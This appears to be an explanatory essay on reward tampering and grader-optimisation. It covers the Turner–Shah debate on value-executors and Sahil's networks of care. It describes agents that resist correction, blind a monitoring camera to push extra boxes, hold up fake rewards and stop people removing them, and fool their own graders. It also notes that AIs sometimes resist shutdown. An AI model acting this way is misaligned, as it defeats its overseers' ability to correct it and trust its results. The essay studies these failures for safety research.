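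- An agent that judges future states by its present function, and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids both the user and the tiles. It collects rocks.
- An agent that judges future states by its present function, but plans as if that function will never change, has no reason to avoid the user. It gets corrected and collects diamonds.
- An agent that tries to maximise the user's intended reward, and treats the user's correction as evidence about it, goes to the user as soon as possible. It then collects diamonds.

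The agent that avoids the user is a world agent. It cares about real rocks and would not be fooled by a picture of one, but for the same reason it resists correction. It judges changes to its goal by its present standards, so it resists them whether they would corrupt a good goal or fix a bad one.

The agent that ignores future changes avoids this problem, but only under two assumptions. Its reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and must score states of the world without regard to what later reward functions will be. Everitt and colleagues point out that the first assumption can easily fail, for example if an agent changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. The agent that learns from the user has an incentive to find out more about what the user intends, and in a bad case it might forcefully interrogate the user.

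In the second world, the agent can tape small pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. A standard reward-maximiser fills its whole view with fake diamonds and then walks to the goal area. If the agent plans with the same camera that determines its reward, the pictures stop it from seeing where it is going. Giving the reward function its own camera removes this drawback and so strengthens the incentive to tamper.

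Everitt and colleagues show that Hibbard's approach can fix this too, by calculating reward from the agent's beliefs instead of from the image. But the reward function then has to interpret those beliefs correctly, or the agent can get reward from beliefs that the function misinterprets. Another solution is to calculate reward from everything the agent has done, so that the function can withhold it for any history that includes taping up a picture. In principle, such a function always exists if some fixed policy reliably does the task. The proof constructs a function that rewards only that policy, so it is of little use to anyone who doesn't already have the policy.

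A later grid world shows that an agent can earn more reward by blocking a camera even when the camera doesn't set its reward. In *MONA* (2025), a paper on preventing reward hacks that take several steps, an agent gets +1 for every box it pushes into a hole, but its designers want only one box in the hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can first block the camera with a box and then push in every box, including the one blocking the camera. With two boxes, it earns 2 instead of 1, minus a penalty of 0.01 for each step. The designers' scoring subtracts 1 for each extra box, so by that measure the result is worth 0 before the penalty. The agent can learn to do this without being told that the camera is a safeguard, because it only has to learn that rewards stop when the camera detects a box.

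### When the reward is the only clue

The agents that avoid tampering all start with some information about what their designers want. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that has to work out its goal from its observations. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the problem using the example of a magic box whose screen shows how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. The example leaves out the difficulty of measuring what people want. A camera reads the screen, and a computer passes the number to the agent as its reward.

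Two hypotheses fit all the agent's evidence. Its reward could equal the number on the box or the number the camera sees. These numbers have always been the same, so past rewards can't show which hypothesis is right. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The reward will jump to 1, confirming the second hypothesis, because the equipment sets the reward from the number the camera sees.

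Even an agent that doubts the second hypothesis has a reason to try this. Suppose it gives that hypothesis only a 1% chance, the box usually shows 0.6, and the agent expects 10,000 more rewards. If the hypothesis is right, the agent can gain 0.4 on each reward, so the expected gain from the test is about 0.01 × 0.4 × 10,000 = 40. To run the test, the agent gives up at most one step's reward, which cannot be more than 1.

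Cohen and his co-authors conclude that such an agent will probably intervene in the provision of its own reward. They need six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about how its world works.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts on them rationally.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that its reward comes from the equipment and not from what the equipment measures.
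4. It can test the hypotheses cheaply.
5. Its actions are varied enough that some sequence of them would give it control of its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat weaker opponents in any contest that it is able to win.

The last two assumptions make the trick with the piece of paper dangerous. To keep its reward at 1, the agent has to stop people from taking the paper away, and the sixth assumption implies that it will succeed. In an article for The Decoder, the researchers behind the paper say that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a blog summary, notes that the assumption about varied actions is false for an AI that can do only a few simple things, but more plausible for one with internet access.

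The third assumption is harder to judge. Cohen and colleagues write that "no observation can refute" the conclusion that the reward itself was what satisfied us. But an agent's starting assumptions might favour one hypothesis, as a child assumes that a parent's "well done" refers to the drawing and not to the sound of the words. Designers would have to find a way to build in such a preference and make it strong enough to outweigh the large gains from an easy test.

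Cohen and colleagues also discuss possible remedies and their concerns about them, including quantilisers, imitation of people, and *myopia*, which means caring only about rewards in the near future. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) develops a myopic design called BoMAI, whose operator sits with it in a sealed room. The agent cares only about the rewards it receives before the operator leaves, so it has no use for power over the outside world, but the design depends on the agent believing this. It might instead suspect that the reward stored in the computer is what matters, and wonder whether it could trick the operator into starting some process outside that would later change the stored number.

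### Pointing at the right thing

A world agent needs a utility function that refers to the right part of its model. Designers write the function before the agent has learned the model, so they can't simply name a variable in it. Hibbard suggests that they give the agent a description, which it later matches to something in the model. In his example, the function returns 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent has to work out which structure in its model is John Smith, and which feature of that structure is his health. Hibbard accepts that the description may match nothing, or several things.

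It may also match the wrong thing. A good model of the company's vault contains the diamonds, but also the camera, the counting program and the objects that the program would count as diamonds. These went together throughout the agent's training. If "number of diamonds" is matched to the objects that the program would count, the world agent will choose plan C. It will still be applying its present utility function to a correctly predicted state of the world.

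Having a bad pointer differs from having false beliefs. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard's short summary of his approach, gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots themselves while trying to dry their hair. Better information would have prevented the accident, but an agent with a bad pointer would use that information to make more convincing pictures.

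People can't easily supply a correct pointer, because they don't value things in terms of atoms or camera images. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argues that human values are about the variables in people's own models of the world, such as whether a friend is happy. Nobody observes these variables directly, and they need not correspond to anything in an AI's model, or even to anything real. He imagines an AI that learns what someone wants by having them rank pictures of possible worlds. If one world contains a genocide in a distant country that the pictures don't show, the genocide won't lower that world's ranking, although the person would care very much if they knew about it.

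An agent could instead learn what to value. In Dewey's version, it considers many possible utility functions and gives each a probability based on the evidence. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that people value only diamonds and a 30% chance that they value only gold, it will give 10 diamonds and no gold a value of 7. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) similarly treats reward as evidence about the true utility function, not as the thing to maximise. The designers still have to specify what counts as evidence for the right function, though they no longer have to write down the function itself.

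*Embedded Agency* discusses this as the problem of "stable pointers to value", the title of an earlier essay by Demski. It sums up the pattern by saying that "anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked." If the agent's goal is to satisfy people, for instance, it might drug them to make its job easier.

The argument about search also applies to the pointers problem. A utility function with a bad pointer is a metric that differs from the target, even though it measures something in the world and the agent never tampers with it. A stronger search will find more of the states where the two differ. Choosing an agent that cares about the world therefore removes one source of failure, but the agent still has to care about the right part of the world.

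### Designed agents and trained ones

All these results concern agents with aims written down by their designers. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, which uses the same framework to define intelligence, says that the agent's goal is simply to maximise its reward, "so in a sense its goal is fixed". Everitt and colleagues call anything that optimises a reward signal a reinforcement learning (RL) agent. If such an agent can safely seize the signal and get more reward that way, it will do so almost by definition.

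A network trained with rewards is not necessarily an agent of this kind. Everitt and colleagues say their work is solely about *outer alignment*, which concerns whether the reward accurately describes what the designers want. Whether training produces a system that aims at the reward is a separate question that a proof about AIXI can't settle. If it does, the system could be dangerous even without tampering, because it could plan for a high evaluation while leaving the reward channel alone, as Turner's grader-optimisers do.

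Training can teach a network either a fixed habit or a way of following the reward. Suppose a small network is rewarded during training for pressing the left of two buttons. If someone then stops the training and moves the reward to the right button, the network will keep pressing left, because it has learned a habit and has no information about the reward. Now suppose the network receives its past rewards as input, and the rewarded button changes repeatedly during training. This network can learn to try the other button after a few failures, and it will keep doing so after training stops. It has learned to follow the reward, but this is still much simpler than working out that plan B would give a higher reading than making diamonds.

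## The diamond planner and its grader

A diamond-making agent that wants a high reading can get one by changing the program that counts the diamonds. Alex Turner's *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022) argues that an agent can fail just as badly without tampering with any equipment. Turner imagines an AI with two parts: an *actor* that proposes plans, and a *grader* that estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. The designers want diamonds, and their metric is the grader's estimate. The actor wants only to find plans with high grades. Turner calls this *grader-optimisation*.

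The AI researcher Rohin Shah disputed the argument in a long series of comments. The exchange is the most direct debate about whether the danger comes from the motive or the search.

### Wanting the grade

People who propose such designs usually split the work into two jobs: finding a good enough grader, and training an actor to want high grades. Turner argues that complete success at the second job makes the first almost impossible. Suppose one plan would build a factory and make 10,000 diamonds, and the grader correctly gives it 10,000. Another plan would make no diamonds, but it contains an argument so misleading that the grader gives it a billion. The actor will propose the second plan even if it knows that no diamonds will follow, because it cares about diamonds only to the extent that plans that make them often get good grades.

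An *adversarial input* is an input that makes a system go badly wrong, usually because someone designed it to. The actor is looking for adversarial inputs to its own grader. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident that nobody will train a secure one even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor. Checking a plan is often easier than inventing one, but he doubts this holds when the inventor has studied the checker.

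The number of possible plans makes the grader's job harder. If a plan has 100 steps and ten options at each step, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible plans. If only one in 10⁸⁰ would fool the grader, 10²⁰ plans would still fool it. Cutting the proportion to one in 10⁹⁰ would leave ten billion. A grader can therefore be right about almost every plan and still be wrong about the one the actor proposes.

A simpler goal doesn't help. Designers who grade an AI on whether it picks five flowers know exactly what they mean by a flower. But the AI is aiming for a good grade from them, and plans that have nothing to do with flowers can corrupt their judgement.

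One reader objected that this argument is too broad, because a grader could give 1 to a plan for sitting on a chair and chewing bubble gum in one exact way, and 0 to everything else, and nothing could fool it. Turner agreed, but pointed out that the designers of such a grader have written the plan themselves. His claim covers plans they couldn't have specified, which are the ones they would want a very capable AI for.

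### What the word "Goodhart" leaves out

This looks like a standard case of Goodhart's law. Turner accepts that the label may be accurate but thinks it hides the mechanism, because it suggests that the grade is a close proxy for diamonds and that the designers only need a closer one.

Turner compares two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink diamonds and the other white. He expects that either person would make diamonds if they became superintelligent, but that an AI that wanted high evaluations of diamond-making plans would not. The two people's goals differ from each other, and the AI's goal differs from wanting diamonds, so a difference in goals can't by itself explain why only the AI ends up with no diamonds. Explaining that requires working out step by step what each of them would do.

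This is a fair complaint about using Goodhart's law as a complete explanation. But Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial variant already covers an agent that exploits a metric for its own ends, so naming the variant can preserve most of the detail Turner wants.

### Motives, rewards and tampering

Turner's argument is about what motivates an agent after training, so it doesn't apply to every agent that received grades during training. An agent rewarded for touching diamonds might come to want diamonds, rewards or something else. It is a grader-optimiser only if it ends up choosing plans for the sake of their grades.

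The actor can also game a grading rule without interfering with a physical grader. The rule could be how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan if he thought about it for a while. Einstein is dead, so nobody can bribe or drug him, but the actor could still look for a plan that would have misled him.

For the same reason, having an agent judge possible futures by its present utility function isn't enough. This removes its reason to tamper, but if it searches every plan for the one the function scores highest, it will still find plans that the function badly overrates.

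An agent can grade plans without being a grader-optimiser. Turner illustrates this with two stories. In one, a man called Bill finds his workshop windows smashed and his diamonds gone. He considers calling the police, decides how much longer he can afford to think, and drops ideas that seem unlikely to get the diamonds back. In the other, Bill lies on his bed wanting only to believe that he owns diamonds. He has studied psychology and neuroscience to find better ways of deluding himself. Both Bills evaluate their options, but only the second is a grader-optimiser, because his goal is the evaluation itself.

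### Evaluation-child and value-child

Turner's main illustration is a mother whose son has been getting into trouble at school. She can choose what her son will care about:

- *Evaluation-child* cares about doing whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard and behaving well.
- *Value-child* cares about working hard and behaving well.

At first, both boys study. Then evaluation-child learns more about how his mother judges things. She has a crush on the gym teacher, and plans that involve the gym teacher seem slightly better to her, so he studies a little less and spends more time near the gym. When he is much smarter, he works out that his mental model of his mother would give a rating of ten million, instead of the usual eight or nine, to a plan in which he draws some strange symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at a certain angle. Value-child has no reason to draw the symbols,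 because drawing them isn't hard work.

Some readers doubted that a mind like value-child's could exist without secretly maximising some inner score, so Turner described one of the child's mornings in detail. Value-child's friends are talking about a video game before class. He imagines the maths lesson and predicts that he will be daydreaming about the game. He traces the problem to the conversation, so he asks one of his friends about a homework question and walks away from the others.

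Value-child predicts, plans and compares, and he changes his plan because he expects to do little work under it. But he never looks for the plan that he would rate as the most hard-working possible. A good rating is a side effect of his thinking, whereas it is the purpose of evaluation-child's. The discussion of the essay calls an agent like value-child a *values-executor*. Turner describes the story as speculative. It shows how such a mind might work, but not that training would produce one.

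Value-child can still make terrible mistakes. A correspondent imagined him reading popular neuroscience, concluding that brain surgery would make him work harder, asking a friend to operate, and dying. Turner agreed that this could happen. Value-child would have badly overrated the plan, though he hadn't been searching for plans that he would overrate.

Turner also accepts that one part of a mind can fool another. Someone who wants a gold laptop may tell themselves that buying it will stimulate the economy and so help people. Most people would call this motivated reasoning. Turner expects it to disappear once an agent is smart enough to settle its internal conflicts.

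### Why imperfect values might be good enough

Turner defines values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making", and calls each one a *shard*. A shard might amount to the rule "if a plan could easily include more diamonds, change it so that it does". An AI that lost this rule would stop changing its plans in that way, but it wouldn't necessarily create a world without diamonds.

Turner gives two human comparisons. People love their mothers for years, although their feelings must vary a little from hour to hour, so there can't be one exact setting that counts as love. And if he had a strange value that controlled all his decisions whenever someone showed him a particular QR code, his life would probably turn out much the same. With a grader, however, a large error about a single plan could determine the whole outcome.

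His follow-up, *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* (2022), explains the difference. A grader-optimiser directs its intelligence at the grader, whereas a values-executor's values direct its intelligence at the world, so those values don't have to withstand an attack from the agent's own search. If the agent can also think about its own thinking, it will try to avoid adversarial inputs to its values. For example, a student who wants to learn doesn't want a clever argument to convince her that staring at a wall is learning, because she would then learn less.

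Turner also appeals to the *non-adversarial principle*, which holds that designers should never build a computation that is trying to hurt them, even if they expect to stop it. In grader-optimisation, the actor uses computing power to fool the grader, which needs computing power to avoid mistakes. Nobody would build a toaster with the same kind of conflict, such as one with a tiny refrigerator inside that cools the toast while it heats. Turner compares grader-optimisation to building a superintelligent sociopath that cares only about making toasters, then arranging the world so that it can get toasters only by making diamonds. He accepts that some such arrangement might work, and that a perfectly safe grader exists as a mathematical function, but he thinks that nobody will find one and that looking is a mistake.

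### A slightly wrong aim

Shah agreed that the argument is important for a system that searches a huge number of plans and carries out the one with the highest score. He did not accept that designers should therefore prefer values-executors.

Shah argued that whatever happens inside a very capable AI, its plans must be strongly selected for something, or they wouldn't achieve much. Information about what is good has to come from people and somehow influence that selection. If the information gets slightly distorted on the way, strong selection can turn the error into a disaster. The distortion appears in a grader-optimiser when the actor tricks the grader, and in a values-executor when the AI's values differ from the ones its designers meant to give it. Shah said that Turner had described the first danger and ignored the second.

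He illustrated the second danger with *almost-value-child*, who values working hard at challenging things. The boy enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. He is doing exactly what he values, without deceiving anyone.

Shah also argued that considering only two or three plans doesn't make an agent safe, because the danger then depends on where those plans come from. Plans that resemble ones people have already tried would be safer for a while, but people will eventually want new ones. If the plans come from some safe subset, somebody has to say what the subset is and why the AI would stay within it. If the plans have gone through hardly any selection, the AI probably isn't very capable.

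Turner replied that arguments about "selection" are too vague and seem to prove too much, and that Shah was holding the two designs to different standards. Shah asked how designers would get the right values into an AI, but not how they would get the right motive into the actor or specify the right grader. If both designs come out as intended, the AI that cares about diamonds produces them, while the actor that wants high grades produces none, even though its grader cares about diamonds.

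Shah answered that the grader doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that this particular actor can't exploit its mistakes. So Turner and Shah meant different things by a design that works as intended. Turner's successful grader is sincere but can be fooled, while Shah counted the grader as a success only if the actor couldn't fool it.

They also disagreed about what one of Shah's remarks implied. Shah had said that an AI with his present values would be about as good as one with the values he would reach after ideal reflection. Turner took this as support for the view that an AI's values don't need to be perfect. Shah explained that he expected a careful, powerful agent to work out what it would favour after reflection and then do it. That makes unfinished values fairly safe for whoever holds them, but it doesn't help people whose AI has ended up with somebody else's values, or with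 values that nobody holds.

### Rewarding a picture

Shah thought Turner's example of a missing rule was too easy a case, and worried more about rewarding the wrong thing. Suppose an agent in training makes a picture of diamonds, and the trainer mistakes it for real diamonds and rewards the agent. The agent may then have a shard that favours pictures of diamonds. Or the trainer may reward the thought "this will make pretty, transparent rocks", which leads to diamonds at first, but much later the agent fills the universe with clear quartz. Turner had stressed that values do the optimising, and Shah replied that this is why a wrong value is dangerous.

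Turner answered that many such arguments rely on problems specific to graders. But his point about reflection is of limited help here, because an agent that values pictures has nothing to correct.

A commenter who largely defended Turner replied more directly that training can install the wrong motive in either design. Developers who want an actor that seeks high grades may get one that seeks something else, just as developers who want a diamond-lover may get a picture-lover. Grader-optimisation also requires developers to build a grader that the actor can't exploit.

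This commenter also defined what an agent "cares about" as whatever its decisions ultimately depend on. In the video game CoinRun, an agent that has always found the coin at the right-hand end of the level might have learned to go to the coin or to the right-hand corner. Moving the coin and running the agent again shows which it learned. The commenter linked this idea to Kenton and colleagues' definition of agents, which depends on whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects.

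Another commenter argued that grader-optimisation must be harder because it requires both installing a motive and building a secure grader, and the difficulties add up. Shah replied that the size of each difficulty matters. He thought the tools needed to install the motive could also be used to build the secure grader, so the second task would add almost no difficulty.

### A grader that sees the reasoning

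Shah set out his own view of graders after a conversation with Turner. He said Turner had been picturing a grader that sees only a finished plan, such as an instruction to make a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond. Such a plan is easy to disguise because the sequence doesn't reveal what it is for. A values-executor seems safer here because the part that judges the plan has access to the thinking behind it.

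Shah replied that a good grader would have this access too. It could see all the reasoning behind the plan, and perhaps the actor's whole training history. If the actor chose the sequence because the grader would misjudge it, the reasoning would show this. He agreed that people wouldn't need such a grader once they had built a values-executor, but argued that they would need the grader to build it. Without the grader, they might reward the agent that put a picture in front of the camera.

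Shah made the same argument about what happens as an AI becomes smarter. Turner's side could argue that trainers only have to reward a values-executor correctly during training, while a grader has to judge every plan the actor ever produces. Shah replied that a values-executor also has to be careful to improve itself safely. He thought several people would destroy themselves if people could edit their own brains. A wise values-executor would think ahead and reject changes that might alter its values. Similarly, a wise grader would reject any plan that made the actor much smarter without improving the grader, and would approve plans to make the grader wiser.

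Turner strongly disagreed with this comment, but postponed a full reply until they had settled whether his own sketch of an agent that values diamonds counted as a grader-optimiser. His essay had already advised against adding more graders or trying to make one very smart. He also did not expect any rule to exclude all adversarial plans, because the actor would look for plans that fooled the rule. He added that a grader that sees one plan at a time may not use a consistent scale. If one copy of the grader scores a plan to help at a soup kitchen and another scores a plan for political activism, neither can compare its score with the other's, and an actor could exploit the differences.

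Turner's defender made the requirement more exact. It isn't enough for the grader to give good marks to plans that would make it more secure. If G is the grade, there must be some plan h that strengthens the grader such that

G(h) > G(f) for every plan f that fools it

Otherwise, the actor will skip the improvements and propose the plan that fools the grader. Shah accepted this condition but did not see how it settled the choice between designs.

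A related exchange was about an ideal grader, such as a simulation of a wiser humanity that judges each plan. Turner counts an AI that seeks this simulation's approval as a grader-optimiser. He makes an exception for an AI that correctly computes which program those wiser people would recommend, runs it and shuts down. A commenter objected that the simulation could score the plan "run that program, then shut down" as 1 and every other plan as 0, which would make the approval-seeking AI just as safe. Turner agreed that this works if the simulation only has to match the text of the plan. If it has to detect whether a plan that claims to run the right program actually runs another, the actor can still try to deceive it.

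### Mistaken by whose standards?

Turner's defender first claimed that grader-optimisation is a bad design even from the agent's point of view, and that any agent that thought about it would give it up. Shah replied that an agent with no standards apart from its grader's output can't regard that output as mistaken. AIXI, the theoretical agent that maximises its reward, wouldn't get more of what it wants by losing interest in reward. The defender conceded the point.

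Turner said that he had meant the conflict between the AI and its designers. A values-executor might stumble on a plan that it overrates, but it wants to avoid this, while a grader-optimiser seeks such plans out. Shah asked what makes such plans errors. The Bill who wants to believe that he owns diamonds isn't making a mistake by his own standards when he deludes himself. He might even study consciousness before putting electrodes in his brain, to make sure that the person enjoying the belief would still be him.

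Shah added that a values-executor also has to protect its goal from its own cleverness. He described an AI that runs so many diamond factories that a saving of 0.001% matters a lot. It finds a cheaper process that introduces impurities and has to decide whether the product still counts as diamond. In a sense, when it searches for efficiency, it is also searching for weak points in its idea of a diamond. The defender replied that the AI wants diamonds at every stage of this reasoning, including when it examines its own concepts, so it could look for a saving that doesn't raise the question. It could also refuse to relax its standard because it predicts that small concessions would eventually lead to a universe full of things it doesn't now count as diamonds.

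Shah is right that something counts as an error only by some standard. By the designers' standard, an AI that values pictures of diamonds is just as wrong as deluded Bill and has just as little interest in changing. But a narrower version of the difference Turner describes still holds. If designers succeed in giving an AI the value they intended, its efforts to avoid mistakes also serve them, whereas if they succeed in making a grader-optimiser, its interests still conflict with theirs wherever the grader is wrong.

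Shah wanted to compare results rather than what the agent "cares" about. He asked for a story in which a grader-optimiser causes a disaster and no similar story applies to a values-executor. If someone offered the story of an AI that hacks its brain to feel rich in diamonds, he could reply with a similar story about a values-executor. Its trainers rewarded it while it was looking at diamonds, so it came to value the visual impression of them, and it hacks its brain to get that impression.

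### Wide searches and good motives

One commenter on Turner's essay doubted that a good motive protects someone who searches widely enough. Considering more plans makes a person more likely to find a brilliant one, but also more likely to find a very harmful one that they mistake for a good one. They can limit how many plans they consider, choose carefully where to look, or improve their judgement so that they can safely search further. The commenter asked whether it still makes sense to deny that someone is a grader-optimiser if they end up comparing a very large number of plans.

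Turner said that it does. Someone like this wouldn't want the highest-rated of all possible plans. They might be curious to read it but wouldn't want to carry it out, while a grader-optimiser would be delighted to have it. This difference is a useful test of motive, but it doesn't remove the commenter's worry, because a well-meaning person can still come across a plan that deceives them.

Shah separated search from motive by changing one part of an agent at a time. He started with an agent that gets suggestions from a model of ordinary plans, predicts how many diamonds each would make, and picks the best. He then replaced the source of suggestions with a search for whatever input would get the highest evaluation. He agreed that this agent was more likely to find a plan that fooled it, but attributed this to the new search method rather than to the agent having become a grader-optimiser.

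He then modified the original agent to rate plans by the output it predicted its evaluator would give in the future. The modified agent might therefore approve a plan to trigger an arithmetic fault that made the evaluator return infinity, which the original agent would have rejected. Shah attributed this to a bad grader. Turner's distinction fits the case well, because the modified agent treats the evaluation as the result to bring about.

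The first change makes the agent less safe even though it still wants real diamonds. Turner's essay largely allows for this, since it objects both to choosing the highest-scoring of all possible plans and to wanting high grades. It objects to both because they lead to the plans that an evaluator misjudges most.

Another commenter thought the essay conflated two claims about people. If a person's "grader" is the feeling that something is a good idea, the first claim is that people do what they feel motivated to do, which is almost true by definition. The second is that people think about how to get that feeling and do whatever will produce it, which describes some hedonists but not people in general. The commenter thought Turner seemed to be rejecting the first claim when he discussed algorithms and the second when he discussed value-child and Bill.

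In this commenter's account, an agent's goals are always attached to some part of its internal map of the world. That part may represent diamonds or the agent's own evaluator. In either case, the agent's evaluations guide what it does. The commenter accepted that powerful training methods might move an agent from the first kind of goal to the second, but denied that this was inevitable. Turner replied that he couldn't find anything to disagree with. He objected only to an agent that makes its evaluations its goal, not to one that is guided by them.

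### The remaining disagreement

By the end, neither side thought the other design was plainly hopeless or its own plainly safe. Shah agreed that the two designs differ, and Turner's defender agreed that it isn't obvious which is more promising. Shah also thought that most AI systems in the near to medium term would probably have direct goals, such as making diamonds, even if their developers trained them using elaborate grading methods with human oversight. Turner agreed that these methods would produce direct goals, and was glad because developers would then not get grader-optimisers.

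The disagreement that remained can be written as a comparison of probabilities. Let X mean that the developers succeed in giving the AI the motive they intend, and suppose for simplicity that this is equally hard in both designs. Let Y mean that the grader withstands everything the actor tries. The chance of success is

- P(X) for a values-executor
- P(X) × P(Y given X) for a grader-optimiser

If P(X) is 50% and P(Y given X) is 10%, the values-executor succeeds 50% of the time and the grader-optimiser succeeds 5% of the time. Turner's argument depends on P(Y given X) being low.

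Shah thought that it might be close to 100%, because X and Y both depend on judging an AI's plans accurately. Trainers who can't do this will reward plans that come from the wrong values and so fail at X, while those who can already have a grader that meets Y. He called this argument loose and said its weak point was that a solution that works 80% of the time might be enough to install a value, while a grader facing a determined actor might need one that works more than 99% of the time.

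Turner's defender thought the shared problem was understanding why an AI chooses what it does. Trainers who could see its reasons could reinforce good ones, even when its plans were too complicated to judge. Shah counted this as accurate evaluation. The defender then asked why anyone who could do this would build a grader-optimiser, which would behave well only while an outside restraint held and would not want to keep that restraint in place. Shah answered that people don't yet know what they want an AI to want. They might prefer one that only does some scientific work, or one that helps them think through what they value, and he thought values-executors were a poor fit for such jobs. He expected some third design to suit them better, but between these two he would choose the grader-optimiser.

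So they still disagreed about whether oversight good enough to teach an AI the right value is also good enough to withstand an AI that wants only a high grade.

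## The copied mind that looks after the wrong body

Turner and Shah disagreed about how to give an AI the right motive, but both assumed that a motive could exist inside one system and point at something in the world, such as diamonds. In his project document *High Actuation Spaces*, the researcher Sahil describes "how to point the AI's caring anywhere at all" as about the hardest part of technical alignment.

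According to *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities (MoSSAIC)*, Sahil's research community has been called High Actuation Spaces, Live Theory, Autostructures and, most recently, Groundless. People often struggled to follow his ideas, so Abram Demski explained them in *What, if not agency?* (Demski, 2025). Demski describes it as a mixture of his own thinking and Sahil's, and he doesn't agree with all of it.

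### One mind, two temperatures

In the central example, someone lying in bed keeps comfortable by moving the blankets, opening a window or turning down the heating. *Questioning Computationalism*, an essay on the same argument, gives a fuller version in which an alien superintelligence instantly scans every molecule of the person and the room, then runs a perfect simulation of both. If the alien computer overheats, it stops working, and so does the simulated person. Nobody tells the copy this, so it keeps adjusting simulated blankets, which do nothing to cool the processor.

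Feeling too hot was a good guide to a real danger for the person in bed, but the copy's same feeling is unrelated to the condition of the machine it depends on. We can think of the felt temperature as a metric and staying alive as the target. Moving the computation to a different machine was enough to stop the metric from tracking the target, without the search for high scores that caused this in earlier cases.

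Sahil uses the example against a popular argument that computers could have minds like ours. According to this argument, people's beliefs and desires depend only on the computation their brains perform, so a computer that performed the same computation could have the same beliefs and desires. Sahil replies that part of wanting something is being able to refer to it. The copy performs the same computation, but when it worries about overheating, it is worrying about a simulated body and not about what keeps the copy running.

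*Questioning Computationalism* poses a dilemma for the popular argument. The copy can't look after itself unless somebody tells it where it is, but once told, it no longer performs the same computation as the person in bed, who heard no such news. So copying a computation doesn't by itself preserve a person's ability to care for what they depend on.

The essay makes the same point about a well-known thought experiment in which engineers replace a person's neurons, one at a time, with tiny computers that behave identically. People usually conclude that the person wouldn't notice. But the computers might need different maintenance from neurons, and a doctor who didn't know about them might put the patient in an MRI scanner, which could damage them.

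A commenter on Demski's explanation added that the blankets still matter to the copy, because it will die inside the simulation if its simulated body overheats. The copy now depends on two temperatures but can feel only one of them.

### Care as a network

If care depends on contact with its object, one mind can't provide all the care that's needed, because nobody is in contact with everything that matters to them. Demski gives the example of an infection, which the immune system attacks before the person notices anything. If it gets worse, the person may treat it, then relatives may help, then a doctor, then several doctors who may operate. Medical research and public health laws support their work.

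Someone who drives on the wrong side of the road meets a similar series of responses. The passengers shout and other drivers honk. If that doesn't work, the police get involved, and if the driver somehow keeps evading them, the army might get involved too.

Sahil calls this a network of care. Each level deals with problems that got past the level before it, even if nobody listed them in advance. People can understand the network without dividing it into separate agents, as long as they know which problems it can handle. It has limits, because something can fool, overpower, outrun or avoid it.

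A fixed metric cannot escalate in this way. Under IBM's line count, padded code counted only as success, whereas a manager who read the code belonged to a small network of care around the software. The outcome pump cut off such a network when it kept the user from pressing the regret button.

On this view, good technology keeps networks of care healthy and helps them respond to more of what people care about. That differs from writing down human values and giving them to a machine to maximise. Sahil doesn't think anyone could write those values down in one go well enough to survive strong optimisation. He wants AI tools that fit particular people and situations closely, so that they gradually become part of these networks.

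### Every risk as indifference

*What, if not agency?* describes all AI risks as *indifference risks*. An AI that understands human values perfectly and betrays people anyway is indifferent to those values, and its superior intelligence lets it overpower the people who would normally stop it. A person who uses AI to cause a catastrophe is indifferent too, and can succeed if an imbalance of power or a failure of regulation leaves those who would prevent it unable to do so.

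"Indifference" has an unusually broad meaning here. Demski says that even someone who hated him would count as indifferent to him, because his preferences wouldn't influence that person in the way he would want. By this standard, any system that chooses plans only by a fixed metric is indifferent to whatever the metric leaves out, however carefully it studies those things to raise its score.

One commenter objected that accidents can come from incompetence instead of indifference, as when a devoted nurse misreads a label. Demski's definition can cover this case because it also counts a concern as neglected when the whole network fails to protect it, and a better network would have caught the nurse's mistake. But if every failure to prevent harm counts as indifference, the claim that all risks are indifference risks is nearly true by definition. It draws attention to the people and institutions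 around an AI, but we can't use it to identify which AI is more likely to cause harm.

Sahil wants AI to have "sensitivity", and a reader raised a related objection, suggesting that a hostile superintelligence would be extremely sensitive to its surroundings in pursuit of its own goals. Sahil agreed that such an AI could be worse than a clumsy one, since a torture chamber designed for one particular victim is worse than a standard one. But he uses "sensitive" in the sense people use when they call a friend sensitive, meaning that what matters to you moves the friend to act. An AI moved only by its own goals would be insensitive to yours. His view is close to that of Turner, who also thinks that what moves a system matters more than how much information it has.

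### Why self-protection might come late

Sahil expects AIs to become very capable in other ways before they become good at protecting themselves or seizing power. He thinks integrated care is hard for an AI to achieve, whether for its own hardware or for people. If he is right, what makes alignment hard also delays one of the main dangers.

His strategy depends on that delay, which people would use to build tools that strengthen their networks of care. AI would turn informal ideas about values into precise ones, and an AI already plotting against people could get those ideas subtly wrong on purpose.

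Living things care for their bodies by default. They feel pain and keep their temperature within a safe range, and each cell works to keep itself alive. Late in life, Daniel Dennett came to think that this might matter for intelligence. *Questioning Computationalism* recounts how he compared a computer chip to a communist economy, because every transistor gets power no matter how useful it has been, whereas neurons have to work for their food.

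Sahil accepts that AIs sometimes resist being shut down, but he doesn't expect them to become good at it automatically as their other abilities grow. He compares a future AI to a person born unable to feel pain. Such people, he says, understand that they must look after themselves but don't feel moved to do it, and they die younger. The AI might likewise work out how to defend itself but fail to do it.

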